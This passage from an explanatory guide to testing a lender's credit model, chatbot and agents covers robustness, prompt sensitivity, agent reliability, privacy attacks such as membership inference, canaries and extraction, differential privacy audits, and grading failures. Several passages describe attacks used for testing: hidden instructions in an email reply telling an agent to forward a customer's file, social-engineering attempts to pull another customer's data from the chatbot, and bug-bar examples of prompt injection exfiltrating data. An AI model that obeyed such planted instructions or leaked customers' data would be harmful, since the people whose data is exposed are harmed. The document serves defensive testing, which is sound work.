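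Testers can check randomly chosen applications for violations, but they may miss rare ones. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) proposes training a simpler model to imitate the real one, searching the simpler model systematically, and checking each suspected violation on the real model. Even a thorough search that finds no violations doesn't prove that there are none. A proof is more realistic for a credit model than for an image model, because an input such as income has a clear meaning and a plausible range. ISO (2023) distinguishes local guarantees, which cover the surroundings of one input, from global guarantees, which cover every possible input, and notes that global guarantees are easier to specify when inputs have clear meanings.

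These tests need to be paired with an accuracy test, because a model that refuses everybody passes every invariance test, and one that ignores income passes the income test. They also do not replace fairness tests. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) warns that a monotonic credit score can still have unequal error rates across groups.

### A new population or period

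To test a model on a later period than the one it was trained on, the model team leaves the most recent data out of training and the testers measure the model's accuracy on that data. The International Actuarial Association calls this data an "out-of-time" sample. A lender has to use the latest period for which it knows who repaid, because last month's borrowers have hardly had time to default.

Accuracy can fall because the model works less well for some groups or because the mix of groups has changed. Suppose a lender's model correctly predicts repayment for 90% of employees and 80% of self-employed people. If four-fifths of applicants are employees, overall accuracy is 88%. If the lender moves into a market where only half are employees, accuracy drops to 85%, even though the model works as well for each group as before. Testers can predict this fall from the old results and the new proportions.

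If accuracy drops from 90% to 84% among employees alone, a change in the mix of applicants cannot explain it. The link between the details in an application and repayment has probably changed, perhaps because higher living costs have made the same loan harder to repay. The lender would then need newer data, while a change in the mix may only require better predictions about self-employed people.

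### Rewording a prompt

Language models can be sensitive to details a person would barely notice. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by a few worked examples, and changed only the character that separated the examples. They tried 30 characters, including commas and hash signs. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scores with the best and worst characters differed by 18.3 percentage points for a small Llama model, 23.5 for a Qwen model and 29.4 for a Gemma model. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% but scored 33% with a question mark as the separator. A Llama model almost nine times larger was no more robust than the small one.

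Some of this sensitivity to prompt wording may come from the grading. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of each prompt. With rigid automatic scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on one science test ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a second language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point. The rigid method had marked many correct answers wrong because of how the model expressed them.

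The human check by Hua and colleagues only partly supports their conclusion that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. People graded the answers to a sample of questions, and for 73% of the questions all 12 versions of the prompt led to the same verdict. For the other 27%, whether the model got the question right depended on the wording. Average accuracy can still stay almost constant, because a new wording can make some right answers wrong and about as many wrong answers right.

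Using a language model as the grader can also bring the problem back. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Hua and colleagues had two graders choose between answers under two equivalent sets of instructions. Rewording the instructions changed the preferred answer on two of ten questions for one grader and three of ten for the other. The sample is small, and the graders had been given the correct answer to each question, which makes grading easier. The lender's testers should also give graders the correct answers where they can.

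The testers could ask the chatbot each question in five wordings taken from real customers' messages. They would report its average score and the share of questions it answered acceptably in all five wordings.

### Agents over repeated runs

An agent can also get a different result when nothing in the request has changed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures this by running each task n times and comparing two figures:

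- average success rate = average over tasks of (successful runs ÷ n)
- repeated-run success = share of tasks in which all n runs succeed

Suppose two agents at the lender each attempt 100 tasks five times, and both have an average success rate of 80%. Agent A completes the same 80 tasks every time and fails the other 20. Agent B completes each task in four of its five runs. Repeated-run success, the share of tasks completed in all five runs, is 80% for A and zero for B. The lender can give the 20 tasks that A fails to staff, but it can't predict which of B's runs will fail.

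*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calculates consistency as the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Agent A therefore scores 1 and agent B scores 0.36. An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so the score means little without the success rate.

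One study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 general research tasks and 26 customer service tasks, five times each. Further runs used five paraphrases of every instruction, altered data formats or injected faults such as failed tool calls. Over those two years the models became much more accurate, but overall reliability improved only slightly, rising moderately on the customer service tasks and barely at all on the research tasks. Most agents handled technical faults well, but paraphrased instructions still lowered the success rates of many. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

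The study is limited because 26 tasks is a small sample and each benchmark used only one design for the agent built around the model. The paraphrase score is accuracy on reworded instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1, so it misses cases where as many tasks start to succeed as start to fail.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends similar measures for financial firms, along with counts of the forbidden actions that an agent attempted but other controls blocked. It keeps the measures separate and sets a minimum for each before the runs begin. Keeping them separate suits the lender because a combined score could let good consistency make up for unauthorised payments.

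### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

ISO and its sister body IEC have a series of documents on testing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, an overview published in 2021, groups the methods into statistical tests, formal proofs and empirical methods such as field trials. It also sets out six steps, from stating the goal to deciding whether the system has met it.

Part 2, published in 2023, covers formal proofs. It describes four properties that testers may try to prove:

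- Stability: the output stays the same when the input changes.
- Sensitivity: the output varies no more than a stated amount.
- Relevance: the right inputs have the most influence on the output.
- Reachability: a system that acts over time can or cannot get into a particular state, such as a collision.

Part 3, a draft by ISO (2025), covers statistical tests and would be the most useful to an assurance team. It requires an organisation to define the conditions in which the system will work, list the changes it should withstand, and justify a threshold for each before testing. Testers must test the changes separately where possible and in realistic combinations, then repeat the assessment while the system is in use. The draft also recommends rechecking the network after moving it to different hardware, which may round numbers differently. National members finished voting on the draft in April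 2026, and ISO still lists it as under development.

The series sets no numerical pass marks. Under the draft, a system counts as robust if its measured drop in performance is below the threshold. This rule does not account for statistical uncertainty unless the organisation adds an uncertainty interval. The series also covers only neural networks. Many credit models use decision trees, so the lender could use the procedure but might not be able to claim that its model meets the standard.

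### When robustness scores mislead

The changes made in a test may not resemble the errors in real applications. Swapping neighbouring letters at random is easy to automate, but customers typing on phones make other mistakes, such as accepting a wrong automatic correction. The lender can collect real errors from applications that customers or staff later corrected, since each provides a faulty version and a correct one. It should also have people check a sample of the artificial changes, because some may alter the meaning. For example, shortening "assistant manager" to "manager" describes a different job, so a changed score would not be a fault.

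Engineers can also tune a model to known attacks. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers repeatedly propose a defence and show that it works against existing attacks, and then stronger or better-tuned attacks weaken it. The testers should therefore withhold some attacks and some kinds of change from the model team, just as they withhold the held-out set. Improving one kind of robustness can also reduce another. Hesse and colleagues found that one long training recipe raised the share of accuracy that models kept under attack from 12% to 47%, but cut the share they kept on corrupted photographs from 50% to 6%.

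Finally, making a model more robust can reduce its accuracy. In 11 pairs of image models, those trained on adversarial examples were 74% accurate on unaltered photographs, compared with 82% for the ordinary versions. Under attack, they kept 52% of their accuracy while the ordinary models kept 12%, so about 38% of their answers were correct, compared with 10%. If every error did equal harm, the robust models would do less harm overall only if attackers altered more than about 22% of the inputs. Few products face that many attacks, but an attacker may aim for errors that do far more harm than ordinary ones. Robustness does not always reduce accuracy, since across all 326 models the more accurate ones also tended to resist attacks better.

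## Privacy tests

A trained model can reveal three kinds of information about the people in its training data. The first is membership, meaning that someone's record was in the data. The second is the record itself, as when a chatbot repeats a customer's letter. The third is a trait, such as a borrower's income, which the model can reveal to someone who knows the rest of the record.

Membership in the training data can be sensitive on its own. If the lender trains a model only on customers who asked for help with debts, anyone who can tell that a neighbour's record was in it learns that the neighbour had money trouble.

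Leaks of personal traits are hard to test for because a model can help someone guess a trait without leaking its training data. A good credit model links income with occupation, so it helps people guess the income of a dentist who never borrowed from the lender. Testers therefore guess the trait for people in the training data and for similar people outside it, and count only the difference in accuracy as leakage.

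### Membership inference

Training lowers a model's error, or loss, on the records it learns from, so an unusually low loss is a sign of membership. It is not a reliable sign, because some borrowers are so easy to predict that any model has a low loss on them. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, correct for this with a test called LiRA, which the lender could run as follows:

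1. Before training, the testers pick several thousand past borrowers and put a random half of them into the training data.
2. The model team trains the credit model, and the testers record its loss on every borrower they picked.
3. The testers train many more models of the same design on random subsets of the data, so that some include a given borrower and others do not.
4. For each borrower, they fit one bell curve to the losses of the models that included the record and another to the losses of those that did not.
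5. They calculate how much better the real model's loss fits the first curve than the second. This ratio is the borrower's score.
6. They name everyone above a chosen score as a member and check the answers.

The result is a true positive rate (TPR), the share of members whom the testers correctly identify, and a false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members whom they wrongly identify as members. Step 3 takes a manageable amount of computing for a small credit model but a very large amount for a language model.

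### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues tested an attack that used only an image classifier's loss to guess which images were in its training data. The attack was right 60% of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members of the training set. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its guesses should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members. The attack was good at recognising non-members, which does little harm to privacy.

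The table compares two invented attacks on 5,000 members and 5,000 non-members.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 60% | 2% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 0.1% |
| Average accuracy | 60% | 51% |
| People named as members | 5,000 | 105 |
| Of these, wrongly named | 2,000 | 5 |

Attack B is barely more accurate than a coin toss, but someone who uses it can be about 95% sure that each person it flags was in the training data. Attack A leaves real doubt about everyone. The lender should therefore base its pass mark on the true positive rate measured at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. Measuring this requires a large sample, because 0.1% of 1,000 non-members is one person.

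Researchers also report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC has the same weakness as average accuracy, because most of the area comes from false positive rates too high for any attacker to use.

### Canaries and exposure

Testers can check whether a language model memorises secrets by planting some in its training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) call these strings canaries in *The Secret Sharer*. Suppose the model team is about to fine-tune the lender's chatbot (train it further) on old customer letters.

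1. The testers write a sentence with a gap, such as "My reference number is" followed by six digits. There are a million ways to fill it.
2. They choose one number at random and add the completed sentence to the training data. They plant other canaries several times each, to see how repetition affects memorisation.
3. The model team trains the chatbot as usual.
4. The testers calculate how probable the chatbot finds each of the million sentences, and rank them.
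5. They calculate the exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

If the planted number ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 20 bits, the highest possible score. At rank 1,000 it is about 10 bits. A canary that the model has not learned is equally likely to have any rank, so it scores 10 or more about once in 1,000 times. With 100 such canaries and a pass mark of 10, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 9%. Raising the mark to 14 cuts that chance to under 1%.

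A secret with high exposure, even one ranked first, may not appear in a chatbot's output, so *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) measures exposure and output separately. In one of the 2018 experiments, the planted number ranked first out of a billion and began with 2, but 0 was the model's most likely first digit. An attacker who knows part of a secret is more likely to extract the rest. A small model trained on financial news and one invented social security number completed the number when given its first few digits.

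The 2018 paper also covers Smart Compose, Google's tool for finishing sentences in emails, which was trained on the emails of millions of users. The researchers inserted canaries between one and 10,000 times among about a billion sequences. They measured no memorization of the rarest canaries. Even 10,000 copies produced an exposure of only 10, too low for their extraction method to recover the canary. Engineers can use such measurements to limit how much a model learns from any small group of users.

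A model may memorise one kind of string but not another, so the choice of canary affects how much memorisation a test detects. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, had a language model write canaries at a high randomness setting, which made them odd but still readable. They planted 3,000 of these in a collection of company emails, held back another 3,000 for comparison, and fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on the emails and planted canaries. These canaries revealed more memorisation than random tokens or invented personal details did, so a lender that planted only random strings might have passed the same model.

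Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting canaries in the training data of the model that the company will release, so that the test result applies to that model. This suits a chatbot, but in a credit model the canaries would be invented borrowers, who might affect decisions about real ones. The lender should therefore train a second copy of the model for the test.

### Extracting training data

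Testers can also try to recover real training text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, in which testers give the model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a training document and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly.

A match may only mean that the text was predictable, since the chatbot can finish "Please do not hesitate to" without having memorised any letter. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore run the same test on comparable text from outside the training data. Given Wikipedia passages from its training data, the open model OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the next ten tokens 7.54% of the time. The rate was about 1.8% for comparable passages it had never seen, so roughly 24% of the apparent extractions were false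 positives. The lender can run the same test on letters it kept out of training, and count a match as memorisation only if its probability is higher than for almost all of those letters.

A model can also memorise text that no attacker could make enough attempts to obtain. For some books, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B gave passages probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁷, which was still too high for text it had not seen. They now want to call text "extractable" only if there is evidence that the model memorised it and the model is nearly certain to output it within a realistic number of attempts. The lender needs both results so that its engineers can learn whether training has a fault and how urgent it is.

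Estimates of the share of training sequences that language models memorise range from 0.1% to 10%. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that these are averages for particular models and procedures, and that repeated text is more likely to be memorised. An average of 0.1% is therefore likely to understate the risk for a customer whose letter appears in the data 20 times.

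### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about how a model is trained. It means that adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any outcome only slightly. Let M be the training process, D and D′ two datasets that differ by one person's data, and S any set of possible outcomes. Then:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails. With δ at zero, an ε of 0.1 means that one person's data can raise the probability of an outcome by at most 11%. An ε of 3 lets the probability rise by a factor of 20, and an ε of 8 by a factor of almost 3,000, so the phrase "differentially private" means little without the value of ε.

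Engineers usually obtain the guarantee by limiting how much any single record can change the model at each training step and then adding random noise. The noise reduces accuracy and can keep the model from learning patterns that appear in only a few records, so the lender should rerun its fairness tests on small groups afterwards.

The testers should also check what counts as one person's data. If the engineers protect each loan record with an ε of 1, a customer with five loans has only the weaker guarantee of an ε of 5.

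### How a test gives a lower bound

A membership test can check such a guarantee. Let S be all the outcomes in which the test names a certain person as a member. If the person's record was in the data, the probability of S is the true positive rate. If it was not, the probability is the false positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Subtracting δ, dividing by the FPR and taking logarithms gives:

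ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) ÷ FPR)

With a true positive rate of 2%, a false positive rate of 0.1% and δ near zero, ε is at least ln(20), or about 3. If the engineers promised an ε of 1, their proof or their code must contain a mistake.

The measured rates are estimates, so *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) uses the lower confidence limit for the true positive rate and the upper limit for the false positive rate. If the 2% true positive rate and 0.1% false positive rate each came from 10,000 independent trials, these limits would be about 1.7% and 0.18%, and the bound would fall from 3 to about 2.2. The paper also derives a corresponding bound from how well the test recognises non-members, and keeps the larger of the two.

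A successful attack gives only a lower bound on how much the model leaks, and a failed one proves little, as in robustness testing. The mathematical guarantee sets an upper limit on ε that holds against every attack, including those not yet invented, provided that the proof and the code are correct. Mitchell and colleagues therefore consider low measured leakage necessary but often not sufficient for treating a model as private.

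### Auditing from one training run

Strictly, each independent trial needs its own training run, because canaries in the same model can affect one another. The classic audit takes hundreds of runs, which is impractical for a large model. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes an audit that needs only one. The auditors toss a coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it. After training, they guess that the canaries with the highest scores were included and those with the lowest were left out, and they may decline to guess about the rest.

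If the training process has a privacy loss of ε and δ is zero, each guess has at most this chance of being right:

e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 1)

For an ε of 1 this is 73%. Suppose the lender's testers make 1,000 guesses and get 800 right. That is far more than an ε of 1 would plausibly allow, and the lower bound on ε at 95% confidence is about 1.25.

Steinke and colleagues tested an image classifier with a proven upper limit of 4 on its privacy loss and obtained a lower bound of 1.8, so the true loss could be anywhere between the two. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) explains that bounds from a single run are valid but can stay below the true value, whereas the classic audit can get as close to it as auditors want if they spend enough time.

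Later work has narrowed the gap. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) used canaries automatically tuned to be easy to detect, which raised the lower bounds severalfold with one auditing procedure. The gains were less consistent when the guarantee was strict. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gets tighter bounds by using the strength of each canary's signal, which earlier methods reduced to a yes or no. Its method requires the auditor to see inside the training process, which is easier to arrange for an internal team than for an outsider.

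### Results on large language models

For years, nobody knew whether membership inference did badly on language models because the models leaked little or because researchers lacked the compute to run strong attacks. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to one billion parameters and ran LiRA, a strong attack, using 128 comparison models for each attack.

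The attack did better than random guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when models were trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data. The AUC was highest, at 0.699, on a model with 85 million parameters, and was 0.553 on the billion-parameter model. More passes made the attack stronger, raising its AUC on a 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. A chatbot fine-tuned with several passes over a small set of letters would therefore probably leak more than the one-pass results suggest.

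A model can pass an extraction test and still reveal membership. Hayes and colleagues also took the 1,000 samples that the attack rated most likely to be members. Of these, 713 were members, but the researchers could not extract any with meaningful probability. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

### The dispute over flawed test sets

Earlier papers had reported much better attacks, with AUCs of about 0.8. Many used test sets assembled after the model was trained. One such set, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from 2023 onward as non-members. Anyone can partly separate those two groups by looking for recent events.

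*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) tested whether classifiers that never saw the language model could tell its training data (members) from other data (non-members), and concluded that test sets that allow this should probably be discarded. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on WikiMIA, a classifier that only counted words identified 94.7% of the members at a 5% false positive rate, far better than the best attack on the same data. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) examined six similar test sets and found strong differences between members and non-members in all six.

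Wang and colleagues built a cleaner test from models trained on text in shuffled order. They picked a point partway through training, then sampled members at random from all the text used before it and non-members from the text used only afterwards. On models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, none of the six attacks they tried had an AUC significantly above 0.5. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) had slightly more success in *OLMo-Detect*. They matched members and non-members on quality, date and vocabulary, and tried 18 attacks on models with between one and 32 billion parameters. The best average AUC was 0.68, and curated mathematics problems were the easiest text to detect. When they deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs changed by up to 0.42, which is more than enough to make a useless attack look effective.

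The most careful evidence comes from an experiment by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They randomly chose one document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted the chosen ones into the training data while repeating a late stage of OLMo 2 1B's training. They compared the resulting model with the official one, which had seen the same data without the insertions. For documents that appeared once, this comparison gave an AUC of 0.767. But with a single threshold for all kinds of document, it identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false positive rate.

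Groups of documents were much easier to detect. With thirteen pairs, the researchers had an 80% chance of showing that the model had trained on a collection. They could also identify most scientific papers individually once the model had trained on them between four and eight times.

The critics are right about the old test sets, and their results show that a document the model has read once is usually hard to identify. The results are much weaker evidence about someone whose details appear many times, so they do not establish that language models are private. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) goes further and argues that an outsider cannot establish an attack's false positive rate without comparable data that was certainly not in training. An internal team can avoid this problem by arranging with the model team to withhold a random sample of records.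 They have to do this before training starts, because nobody can create a proper comparison group afterwards.

### Privacy tests of deployed applications

None of these tests covers information that an application receives after training. The lender's chatbot looks up customers' accounts during conversations, so it could show one customer's balance to another even if its training data contained no personal information.

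To test whether an application reveals one customer's data to another, testers create two invented customers and put a unique code in the first one's file. They log in as the second customer and try to obtain the code. They ask directly, claim to be the first customer's spouse, give the first customer's account number, or ask for a summary of "all recent complaints". They also look for the code right after the first customer logs out, in case the application has stored part of the earlier conversation.

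Testers should search the logs as well as the answers, because the chatbot fails if it retrieves the wrong file, even if its answer does not mention the code. The correction depends on where the fault lies. A search that checks the customer's identity before returning any file is much safer than an instruction telling the chatbot to be discreet. Testers should make thousands of attempts, and a failure should block release.

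Agents raise a different problem because they may be allowed to see information that they aren't allowed to pass on. Suppose a customer tells the lender's agent about a serious illness while asking to delay a payment, and the agent then writes to the customer's employer to confirm their salary. The testers check whether the message mentions the illness, the request for a delay or even the loan. They also check that the message asks about the salary, since an agent that never sends anything would pass a test for leaks alone. In a harder version, the employer replies by asking why the customer needs the money, or the reply contains hidden instructions to forward the whole file.

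The testers have to write down who may receive each piece of information and for what purpose. A list of secret fields isn't enough, because the lender's own hardship team needs to know about the illness.

### The European Data Protection Board's opinion

In the EU, privacy tests can help determine whether data protection law applies to a model. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous information. On 17 December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on when an AI model counts as anonymous.

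The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities should judge each case separately (Varytimidou, *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*). An EDPB (2025) presentation for an April webinar gives two conditions for anonymity. It must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data directly from the model, and equally unlikely that they could obtain it through queries.

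The presentation also lists the attacks that a model should resist:

- membership inference and attribute inference, which is the guessing of traits
- exfiltration, or getting data out of the model
- regurgitation, in which the model repeats its training data
- model inversion, which works backwards from a model's outputs to features of the data
- reconstruction of training records

Test results are only part of the evidence that a model is anonymous. Fox Rothschild's *How Anonymous Is Your AI Model* (2024) lists other factors from the opinion, such as how the developer chose its sources, whether it removed unnecessary personal data and whether it used differential privacy. This is sensible, since a company could otherwise claim its model was anonymous because a few weak attacks had failed.

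The opinion sets no pass mark for any of the attacks, so an authority could reasonably question whether a 3.8% true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate is low enough. *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment*, a legal commentary, notes that the tests are an active area of research and warns that national authorities may apply the opinion differently. Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues, in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, write that organisations had hoped for practical solutions and are "partway there".

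A lender that wants to call its chatbot anonymous should give the authority true positive rates at low false positive rates, canary results at several levels of repetition, and extraction results with a comparison group. It should also give the value of ε if the engineers used differential privacy. A good average AUC would be weak evidence, since the opinion is about whether anyone could obtain personal data, and a model can score well on average even if it has memorised a few people's data. If the evidence isn't strong enough, the lender has to treat the model itself as personal data, which affects its duties to notify people of a leak and to remove what the model has learned about them.

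## Confirming, grading and reporting a failure

A test can fail because the model is faulty or because the test is, and the testers have to find out which before they ask anyone to change the model. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) gives an idea of how often suspected faults are false alarms. The company's security response centre received over 11,000 reports in 2025 and escalated more than 600 to full AI safety or security cases. It classed 28% of the cases as not a vulnerability and 7.4% as not a safety harm, and it could not reproduce another 4.5%. Many of the reports came from outside researchers, so an internal team using fixed tests should have fewer false alarms, though it will still have some.

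### Checking the result

A second tester starts by repeating the run with the same model, data and code. For the credit model, the two results should match exactly. If they don't, one tester probably used the wrong version of the model, data or code. The chatbot's answers vary, so the second tester checks only whether it fails again.

The testers then look for wrong labels. Suppose the chatbot gave 273 acceptable answers out of 300, or 91%, against a pass mark of 95%. The testers reread the 27 failures and find that 15 were right answers marked wrong because the answer key contained an old fee. That raises the score to 288, or 96%, and the chatbot seems to pass. But the old key may also have marked wrong answers as right, so the testers check 100 of the 273 passes at random. They find three that should have failed, which suggests about eight in all. The corrected score is about 280, or 93%,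 and the chatbot still fails. Testers should always check some of the passes, because rechecking only the failures can never lower a score.

Leaked test data usually causes false passes, but it can also cause a false failure when the testers compare two versions. If the old credit model was trained on some of the test records and the new one was not, the new one may look worse when it is better. The testers can search both models' training data for the test records and recalculate both scores without any they find.

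The grader can also be wrong. Microsoft's researchers found significant validity gaps in evaluations that use one language model to judge another. The testers should recheck the grader's error rates and, if they have risen, fix the grader and grade the whole run again.

### Finding the smallest case

Engineers can correct a fault faster if they have the smallest example that shows it. If the chatbot goes wrong at the end of a 16-message conversation, the testers can repeatedly cut the conversation in half and keep whichever half still produces the failure. If one message is responsible, they will find it in four rounds. They have to run each shortened version several times, because a failure that occurs in 30% of runs has a 17% chance of not appearing in five runs, but less than a 3% chance of not appearing in ten.

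No single application can show a gap in approval rates, so testers investigating a fairness failure look for the narrowest group that accounts for most of the gap. Suppose the lender's fairness test found approval rates of 60% for men and 45% for women. Among full-time workers the rates are close, at 62% for men and 60% for women. Among part-time workers they are 42% for men and 22.5% for women. The testers take refused applications from women who work part-time, change one field at a time, and find that removing a career break often turns a refusal into an approval. After confirming the pattern on fresh applications, they can give the engineers pairs of invented applications that differ only in the career break.

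### Grading by severity, likelihood and detectability

Failure mode and effects analysis, the safety-engineering method that Raji and colleagues borrowed for their internal audit, includes a way to grade faults. A team ranks each fault from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it is likely to occur and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three ranks to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. Teams commonly use this number to choose which problem to work on, as Wheeler (2011) explains in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, a study of the method in health care, recommends a team from several disciplines, which at the lender could be a tester, an engineer, a loan officer and a lawyer.

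They might rank three faults like this:

| Fault | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit model approves too few women | 8 | 9 | 7 | 504 |
| Chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for a branch | 2 | 8 | 5 | 80 |
| Chatbot shows a customer someone else's balance | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |

The testers have already found the fault, so the detection rank should describe how hard the harm is to notice in ordinary use. The credit model's rank is high because a woman who is refused credit cannot see how the lender treated similar men.

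The scores rank wrong opening hours above a leak of bank details, which is absurd. Quality Digest explains that multiplying the ranks is invalid because they are ordinal, meaning that they give only an order. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily five times worse. If the team had labelled the top of the severity scale 14 instead of 10, the severities would be in the same order, but the leak would score 84 and rank above the opening hours.

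Some carmakers and their suppliers now avoid multiplying the three ranks. According to the vendor Sensemore, a handbook from the industry bodies AIAG and VDA uses a table that assigns a priority to each combination of ranks, so that low ranks elsewhere cannot cancel out a high severity. The lender could use an even simpler rule, in which severity sets the grade, and likelihood and difficulty of detection can raise it but never lower it.

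The grade then sets the deadline. The lender might require staff to contain a critical fault on the day they confirm it, and to correct a high one within 30 days and a moderate one within 90. A low one could wait for the next planned version. Each finding needs one owner who can assign engineers to it. If the owner misses the deadline, the finding should go automatically to the owner's manager, so that testers don't have to decide whether to complain about a colleague.

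### Microsoft's bug bar

Microsoft publishes a "bug bar", the set of severity classes it uses for security faults in AI. An early version by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) covered only deliberate attacks. The company announced a fuller classification in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). The current version has four classes, and a fault's class often depends on how confidential the exposed data are. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which pays outside researchers for reporting faults, uses the same classes to set rewards. The last column gives the standard reward for a complete report of either of the two kinds of AI fault that the bug bar covers.

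| Class | Example of an AI fault | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Hidden instructions make a model send out another user's data without that user clicking anything | $8,000 |
| Important | The same attack, but the user has to click; or someone reconstructs confidential training records | $4,000 |
| Moderate | Someone can tell that a confidential record was in the training data | $1,000 |
| Low | Someone can tell that a public record was in the training data | None |

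An incomplete report earns a tenth as much, and the fault has to be reproducible on the latest version of the product.

The class also affects how soon Microsoft repairs a fault. For software that customers install, Microsoft (2018) said it prioritised Critical and Important faults for its monthly updates, while less severe ones usually waited for the next version. Microsoft tells customers to install Critical updates immediately and Important ones at the earliest opportunity. For online services, Microsoft promises to prioritise the same two classes but gives no deadline.

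The bug bar is much less useful for fairness. Microsoft lists unequal treatment as a "content-related issue", along with hate speech and false information about elections. Microsoft decides only whether such issues are in scope for investigation and doesn't assign them a severity. Its bounty programme does not normally pay for these issues, although people can still report them. A lender that copied the bug bar would therefore have no severity grade for unequal treatment, its most serious finding.

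It might also grade some privacy failures too low. Microsoft never rates membership inference above Moderate. But if a model was trained only on customers who asked for help with debts, learning that someone was in the training data reveals that they asked for that help. This is as harmful as revealing a trait, which Microsoft rates Important when the data are confidential. The lender should grade the fault by what an outsider would learn about the customer.

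### What a usable report contains

The engineers, lawyers and managers who read a test report will have different questions, and most of them did not see the test. A report on the lender's fairness failure could contain:

- Version: the exact version of the credit model, its cut-off and the test code.
- Data: 3,000 applications from January to June, kept from the model team, including those that staff typed in during phone calls.
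- Metric: the approval rate for women divided by the rate for men.
- Result and interval: 0.75, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 0.81.
- Pass rule: the whole interval must lie above 0.80, so the model fails.
- Affected people: mainly women who work part-time. The model would have needed to approve 65 more of the 1,000 women to pass. If 12,000 women apply in a year, that is about 780 loans.
- Known limits: the testers inferred sex from the applicant's title, and 4% of applicants gave none.
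- Not tested: ethnic groups, combinations of sex and age, interest rates, and applications that came through brokers.

The number of affected people is often missing from technical reports, but managers need it more than the ratio. The list of what the testers left out keeps a reader from assuming that the model treats ethnic groups equally because the report mentions no problem. The testers should also keep facts apart from opinions about the law. They can write that the ratio is 0.75, but should leave it to the lawyers to judge whether that is unlawful and whether legal privilege can protect any part of the report.

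### Rating a whole system

A board may want one grade for a system instead of a file of findings. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a rating with four levels, in language from financial auditing:

1. The assessors did not have enough access to evaluate the system.
2. They had access, and the system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
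4. The system meets best practice.

Assessors interview everyone from executives to users and collect data, code and documents. They then grade each stage of the system's life, from the original idea to monitoring, as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. They grade the organisation's process separately from the results.

Level 1 is a good idea that the lender could copy, since it prevents a team from presenting "we could not check" as "we found nothing wrong". But the rating can't replace a report on a failed test, because an engineer can't learn from a level 2 which input to change. The framework also weights its categories equally, but a severe fairness failure should count for more than a gap in the project's planning.

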